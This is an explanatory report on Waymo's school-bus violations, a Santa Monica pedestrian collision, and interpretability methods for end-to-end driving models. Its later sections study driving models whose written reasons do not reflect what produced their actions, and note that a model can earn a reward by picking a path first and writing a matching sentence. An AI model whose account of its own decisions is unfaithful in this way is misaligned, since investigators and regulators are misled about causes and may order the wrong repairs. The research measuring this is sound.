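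The explanation is detailed and plausible, but it is the company's account of its own software. It also doesn't seem to fully explain why Waymo cars pass school buses. The engineers were investigating "increased rates" of such events, so some had probably happened before the update. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release.

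### The remote assistant's answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, two months after the hotfix, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus loading students in Austin. The bus was on the other side of an undivided street, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

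A Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped. Four of the five passed before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt.

This doesn't look like the fault Waymo had recalled, because the question was about the bus's signals rather than whether the car was blocking anything. Recognising the signals may have been a separate problem, since Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". If so, the hotfix could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented this violation.

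The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". The video may have been unclear or delayed, or the assistant may have misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. Each cause would need a different remedy, such as a better video link, a differently worded question or more training. Waymo could also program its cars not to pass a school bus when their sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. That would have prevented the January violation, provided the car had recognised the arm.

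A remote assistant is meant to make the car safer when the software is uncertain, but in this case stopping was right and the assistant's advice made things worse. An assistant's answer can determine whether a car that has stopped as a precaution remains stopped, so a safety case needs evidence of how often those answers are wrong.

NHTSA had already asked in its December request what criteria the software and the remote assistants used to decide that a car could pass a stopped school bus. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance, according to School Bus Fleet.

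### Whether the fix worked

Waymo installed the hotfix between 5 and 17 November. Within weeks, Austin's school district thought it had failed. The district's lawyer complained of five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

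Later violations are harder to dismiss. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, five more than in late November, although the schools had closed for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays in between. The rate per school week had probably not fallen much, though five violations are too few to be sure. The NTSB later added a 25 March violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

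On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the recall remedy. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the remedy failed.

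Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it halved the weekly rate, because the period after the fix may be much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between the wide deployment and the end of the rollout. At half that weekly rate, there would be about 33 more over the next 30 school weeks, which is more than 60% of the total. To tell whether the fix reduced the rate, one would need the number of incidents in each period, but NHTSA marked its total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing.

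The available counts measure different things, so nobody can add them together or compare them directly.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault, September to November 2025 | NHTSA |
| 19 | Violations documented by Austin's schools by late November 2025 | Topka |
| 24 | Austin's total by mid-January 2026 | School Transportation News |
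| 9 | Violations recorded by Atlanta's schools since May 2025 | Education Week |
| 6 | Violations in Atlanta, in a report of November 2026 | Claims Journal |
| Confidential | All the incidents that NHTSA identified | Bot Mutiny |

Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". In the autumn of 2025, its cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, they would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026. If Waymo's statement is complete, chance could not plausibly explain the drop, so either the cars had improved, they were meeting far fewer school buses, or police and schools had become less likely to issue citations.

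NHTSA and Waymo could therefore both be right. The evidence is consistent with the hotfix repairing the August fault, violations with other causes continuing into the spring, and later changes dealing with many of those. But the claim about the later changes relies on Waymo's own account, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars waiting at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and crossed quickly between that car and the large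 SUV ahead of it.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so this difference would be a large benefit.

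Waymo supplied the impact speed and the model of a human driver. The NTSB's preliminary account, drawing on video from the car and a school surveillance camera, confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also cautions that the comparison is "not that simple".

The claim about reaction time is plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, braking about a quarter of a second earlier reduces the speed at which the car hits the girl from 14 mph to 6 mph. A computer that monitors the road continuously could well brake that much earlier.

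A more important question is whether a careful human would have been driving at 17 mph. If the modelled human starts at the Waymo car's speed, as the simulated driver NIEON does, the comparison tests only the reaction. A lower speed would have made a large difference.

A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v₀ to speed v₁ travels (v₀² − v₁²)/(2a), and a car braking to a stop from speed v travels v²/(2a). The second distance is no longer than the first if

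v² ≤ v₀² − v₁² = 17² − 6² = 253, so v ≤ 15.9 mph

The braking rate cancels out of the calculation. If the girl had appeared at the same distance, a Waymo car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just short of her. For the modelled human driver, whose impact speed was 14 mph, the same calculation gives 9.6 mph as a speed low enough to stop in time. A person with ordinary reactions who had slowed to 9 mph beside the queue would therefore not have hit her either. A slightly higher speed might also have avoided the collision, because a slower car covers less ground before its driver reacts.

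The speed limit where the collision happened was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before that point. The car would have covered that distance in about two seconds. Its log would show whether it was exceeding 15 mph inside the zone, but the log is not public.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. This is the right question, but investigators cannot answer it with Waymo's model. Attentive drivers react quickly when a child appears, but careful drivers, the legal standard in several countries, also slow down beforehand when they see a line of cars outside a school, because they expect a door to open.

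The car did better after the impact than Cruise's had in 2023. It stopped almost immediately and stayed there until a remote assistant, who had called the emergency services, told it to move to the kerb. NHTSA is examining this response too.

### From one event to a rate

An investigation can show that something is possible and how it happened. When one car moved off because of the August update, this was evidence about every car running the update. A single driver's distraction in Tempe is only weak evidence about other drivers in Arizona.

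The events investigators learn about are rarely a random sample. Waymo had to report the Santa Monica collision under NHTSA's crash-reporting order because its car had hit someone. If a car illegally passes a school bus without a collision, the violation may become known only if someone films it. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, and NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case through the media. A city whose buses have no cameras could have just as many violations without being investigated.

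Even with a complete count of violations, calculating a rate requires knowing how many times the cars encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by mid-January would be a rate of 1.2% if its cars had met 2,000 stopped school buses, or 0.012% if they had met 200,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each car, but the figures are not public.

The same gap affects comparisons with human drivers. Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report gives no rate for Waymo cars or human drivers. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, so human drivers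 also make this error. But the NTSB chose that bus because a Waymo car had passed it, so the incident is not a fair sample of human driving.

The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, stressed that none of the incidents had involved a collision. But by the rule of three, zero collisions in 24 violations is consistent with a collision rate as high as 3/24, or one in eight such passes. The true rate is probably far lower, but 24 violations are too few to prove it. In one of them, a student was crossing the street when the car moved off.

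Measuring how often a software release illegally passes stopped school buses would take fewer miles than measuring its death rate, which takes hundreds of millions. If a release met 3,000 stopped school buses without illegally passing one, we could say with 95% confidence that its true rate was below one in 1,000. Waymo's logs should already contain most of the necessary data. If NHTSA published how many stopped school buses each release met and how many it illegally passed, outsiders could judge whether the November fix had worked.

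## Interpretability as evidence for approval and after an incident

A count of violations can show whether a fix worked, but an investigator also needs to know why the car drove as it did. Interpretability methods are ways to find out why a learned model produced a given output. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused that output. Unfaithful explanations can be very convincing, so every method needs a faithfulness test.

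In a hypothetical case, a driverless car follows a van towards a crossing without traffic lights on a rainy evening. A man with an umbrella steps off the kerb. The van drives through, and the car follows it, passing a metre in front of him. An investigator wants to know whether the car missed the man, expected him to wait, or copied the van. Four different things might count as an explanation: the car's record of detected objects and predicted paths, a heat map of the camera image, features that researchers find inside the network, and a sentence the model generates to explain its decision.

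### Detected objects and predicted paths

If the log lists the man and records a prediction that he would stay on the kerb, the detector worked and the prediction failed. In a strictly modular car, this record is faithful by design because the planner receives only the list and the predictions. No other information about the man could have influenced the path.

An end-to-end model may also output a list of objects, but the list often comes from a side branch of the network that the planner doesn't have to use. To test whether the list affects the planned path, a developer can delete a listed person from the model's internal representation and see whether the path changes. If it doesn't, the planner wasn't using the list.

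Separate modules can also be hard to interpret when they influence each other, for example when the predictions depend on the car's plan and the plan depends on the predictions. Ullrich and colleagues warn that this circular dependence can produce bad behaviour even when every value passed between the modules is permissible.

A model's output can also be misleading. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined GTRS, a driving model that scores each candidate path separately for collisions, progress, obeying traffic lights and so on. Its traffic-light score is highest when there is no light. An investigator who finds a perfect score therefore can't tell whether the model recognised a green light or failed to notice a red one. They suggest that future models score the evidence for a violation instead.

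### Heat maps

An attribution map colours each part of the image by how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. In the invented case, a map that was bright on the van and dark on the man would suggest that the car was responding to the van.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Maps from the simplest method did change, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, kept producing nearly the same picture, with crisp outlines of the objects in the image. Those maps looked convincing but depended more on the image than on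 the model.

A map that passes this check can still mislead. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that a model may respond to lighting or weather, which no single bright patch can show. In GTRS, the network's structure also tended to produce high values in the middle of the image, where the vehicle ahead usually is, so a bright patch on the van might be an artefact. To find out, the investigator would have to remove the van from the image and see whether the car behaves differently.

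### Features inside the network

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. A developer might record that activity in 10,000 scenes, half of them with a pedestrian about to cross, and train the probe to tell the two halves apart. If the probe succeeds on new scenes, the network contains information about the pedestrian, but the planner may not use that information.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that expresses the neurons' activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then name a feature, for example "car ahead", by looking at the scenes that activate it most strongly.

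*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a planner with one front camera. The features fell into four groups, corresponding to left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. These groups alone were enough to recover the car's route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. This is less impressive because the route instruction was one of the model's inputs.

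The breakdown of the features' variation by input is more informative. The route instruction and the car's recent motion alone accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. The camera image accounted for 14.3% on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

Heavy reliance on recent motion is a known danger in models that learn by copying people. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the problem. Suppose a model learns from videos in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The model can predict braking almost perfectly by watching the light, without learning to look for pedestrians. On the road it won't brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The paper also reports that, in simulated tasks, models could perform worse when given their previous action as an extra input.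 The car in the invented case might similarly have kept moving because it was already moving.

Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether their features affected driving. They edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and noted which features responded. They then amplified those features and measured whether the planner braked harder. Braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect. An investigator who found a "red light" feature active could therefore conclude very little about whether it made the car brake.

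Motzkus and Bernhard found more specific faults. In GTRS, "car ahead" features influenced the traffic-light score, probably because a vehicle close in front often means a junction is near. In another model, iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features, so the model seems to have ignored that camera. An approval authority would want to know this if a manufacturer cited the rear camera as a safety measure.

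They then switched off three suspicious features in GTRS. Its overall driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Its collision-avoidance score rose from 0.918 to 0.972, while its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. This is good evidence that the features affect the model's choices, at least on a benchmark. But inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the features describe a close approximation of the original model. The repaired model is also a new version that would need its own assessment.

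### Written reasons

Some new driving models write a short reason for their decision before they plan a path. The best known are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a language model that processes the camera images and writes a sentence linking a decision to its cause, such as slowing down for a pedestrian at a crossing. A separate decoder then produces the path from both the images and the sentence.

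Alpamayo learned to write these sentences from 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons for the driver's decisions. Another AI model wrote most of the reasons, and people checked or wrote about a tenth. The labeller looked for possible causes in the two seconds before a human driver's decision, then used the next six seconds to see what the driver did. Alpamayo therefore learned to write what an observer would say about a human driver, which may have little to do with how Alpamayo chooses a path.

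NVIDIA tried to connect the model's text to its planned path with reinforcement learning. A set of rules compared the manoeuvre described in the text with the path, and rewarded the model only if both the steering and the speed matched. Consistency rose by 37% in a small version of the model, but a model can also earn the reward by choosing a path first and writing a sentence to match.

A model that writes out its reasons can also drive better, even if those reasons don't explain its driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for a version that wrote no reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning functional and distinguish it from faithful reasoning. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes and had a person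 judge the reasons. The later model often planned a better path even when its reasons were no better, or were worse.

### Do the reasons affect the driving?

The direct way to find out is to change only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They measured how far each edit moved the planned path and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. The next table gives the results as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking all the cameras.

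| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision rewritten as a different one | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether text was present than on its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning. Manalu and colleagues consider even its response weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is a harsh standard. The 19% corresponds to about two metres at the end of the path. That could be nearly all the change expected if the text went from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but far too little if it went from "keep going" to "stop". A better test would compare each new path with the one the car would take if it followed the new text.

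They also checked whether the path went in the direction that the unedited text gave.

| Model | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (first data set) | 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA (second data set) | 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 155 | 46% |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. The test may be unfair to them because it uses only the end point of the path. A car that nudges right around a truck and returns to its lane within six seconds could end up to the left or right of the line it started on.

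AutoVLA's high scores do not prove that its text is faithful either. Its path usually agreed with its text, but negating the text hardly changed the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which could produce both the text and the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in models that derive the text and the path from shared visual features.

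Foutter and colleagues show formally that the scene, the reason and the action must be consistent with one another if the path depends on the text, but that such consistency doesn't prove the dependence. They trained a critic to spot inconsistencies and used it to train a planner. On about 20,000 German scenes, the share of fully consistent explanations rose from 28% to 61%. The AI model that graded these results had also supplied the critic's training labels, so the critic may partly have learned that model's biases.

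Manalu and colleagues tested a different link by erasing from the images the object that a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. The model's new text never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same. Conversely, *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites tests in which small changes to the image made Alpamayo-R1 plan a collision while its stated reason stayed the same.

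Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate in 17% of them and its path in 15%, but both were appropriate in only 5%. With their own planner, both were appropriate in 8%, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five scenes compared with three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The models had also never trained on AI-generated images, so these low figures are weak evidence of how they would handle real hazards.

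NVIDIA has since released the weights of a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 4 August 2026, according to its *LLM Info*. NVIDIA says the model's written reasons let developers connect what it observed with what it did, and support safety work aligned with ISO/PAS 8800. The experiments above used earlier models, so the new one may do better.

Alpamayo 2 Super is meant to run in data centres, where developers use it to train smaller models for the car. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using the reasons it generates to evaluate those smaller models. That could work well for criticising a smaller model's driving, much as a driving instructor can say what a pupil should have done, but it doesn't explain why the smaller model drove as it did.

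### Replaying the failure to yield

In counterfactual replay, the investigator changes one thing in the recording of an incident, runs the same software version on it again and checks whether the system's action changes. This does not require interpreting the network.

In the invented case, the investigator first replays the recording unchanged. If the car now yields, the log is incomplete or the software is a different version, and any later results would be unreliable. Some models are also partly random. Alpamayo-R1's decoder, for example, starts each path from random noise. The investigator therefore runs every version of the scene 100 times, using the same set of random numbers for each version.

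| Change to the recording | Runs in which the car yields |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Umbrella removed | 6 |
| Rainy evening changed to a dry afternoon | 9 |
| Parked car across the street removed | 5 |
| Van removed | 91 |

The parked car is a control, since it should not affect the decision. Removing it made almost no difference, so the editing itself probably did not change the result. The small effects of the umbrella and the weather could be due to chance. Removing the van made the self-driving car yield nearly every time, which strongly suggests that it was following the van through the crossing. The investigator can replay other recordings in which the car follows a vehicle over an occupied crossing to find out whether the fault is general.

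Suppose the model had written, "Keep speed because the crossing is clear." An investigator who believed this would conclude that the car had missed the man, and might ask the company for more training images of people with umbrellas. The replay shows that those images would probably not have fixed the problem.

Replay can miss two causes that were each enough to produce the same decision. If either the van or the darkness alone would have made the car drive on, removing just one would change nothing. The investigator would have to remove them together, and with ten suspected causes there are 45 pairs to try. The edits must also be realistic and agree across sensors, since removing a van from the camera image but not from the lidar data creates a scene that no car would meet. Manalu and colleagues checked their edited images by hand and discarded those with visible flaws. As with any log replay,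 the recording no longer fits once the car acts differently, so the method is most reliable for the first changed decision.

Replay also requires the complete sensor log, the exact software version and the random numbers it used. A UN proposal would add camera images to the on-board record. These would help an investigator see the man, but would not be enough to rerun the car's decision.

### What rules and investigators rely on now

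No current rule for driverless cars appears to require interpretability. UN Regulation 185 requires a recorder and a safety case, however the software is designed. NHTSA's list of possible new guidance chapters, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes none on explaining a model's decisions. The nearest equivalent is the EU AI Act's transparency requirement for high-risk systems, which may eventually cover some learned traffic signals. It requires that operators be able to interpret a system's output and use it properly, so a city could meet it without knowing how the network works.

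Investigators already make good use of readable intermediate outputs. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash depended on the car's record of its changing classifications and predicted paths. NHTSA asked for planned and predicted paths in the school bus case. The written explanations in that case came from Waymo, not the driving model. No published investigation appears to have relied on a heat map, a feature inside a network or a model's written explanation of its own decision.

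### Should approval depend on an explanation?

On 3 October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end models to the UN group that drafts the rules for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the paper recognises the models' advantages, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. But it also raises concerns that there is limited insight into how the models make decisions, that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that the root cause of an accident is difficult to find. Japan proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end models need requirements of their own, and finally consider amendments.

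The best argument for such requirements is that it is hard to repair a fault without knowing its cause. Waymo could trace its recalled school bus fault to a new prediction method because its engineers could examine that part of the system. With a model that has no readable intermediate steps, a company might know only that violations rose after a certain release. It could retrain the model and see violations fall without knowing whether the fault had gone or would return in a slightly different situation.

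Developers of end-to-end models can argue that replaying an incident and testing at large scale can locate a fault without anyone understanding the network. This answers the concern about root causes well, provided the company has kept everything the replay requires. The argument is less convincing before approval, when there is no incident to replay and testers have to guess which situations to try.

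Others think safety results should be enough for approval. Learner drivers get licences without anyone examining their brains, and people often give inaccurate reasons for what they did. If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until someone can explain its decisions would lead to avoidable deaths. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN guidance on the competent and careful driver treats that standard as technology-neutral, which lends this view some support.

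However, the results for a release usually arrive after the company has replaced it. The comparison with a learner driver is also weaker than it seems, because examiners know from long experience how people who pass the test tend to drive afterwards, and one driver's bad habit doesn't spread to a whole fleet. An explanation that revealed a learned fault before release would be valuable, but so far interpretability methods have done this only for research models.

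Another objection is that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none. It may lead an assessor to approve a dangerous car or an investigator to order the wrong repair, as with the umbrella, whereas an assessor with no explanation knows that something is missing. A rule requiring explanations would also encourage companies to train models to produce sentences that assessors like.

Supporters of written reasons can answer that even an unreliable reason suggests something to test, and that a mismatch between the text and the path could warn of trouble while the car is driving. *Alpamayo-R1* lists such cross-checks as an advantage of written reasoning. With current models, the warning would hardly be usable because it would go off too often. By Manalu and colleagues' measure, Alpamayo-1.5's path contradicted its stated direction in 84 of 155 scenes.

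The objection is right about untested explanations, but it doesn't justify ignoring tested ones. Regulators could let companies offer no explanation of the network. If a company cites one in its safety case, it should have to show that changing the supposed cause changes the driving. Regulators should also require every company to keep the logs, software versions and random numbers needed for replay, and to let investigators choose the edits. This requirement would directly address Japan's concern about reproducibility, and it could apply equally to modular and end-to-end cars.
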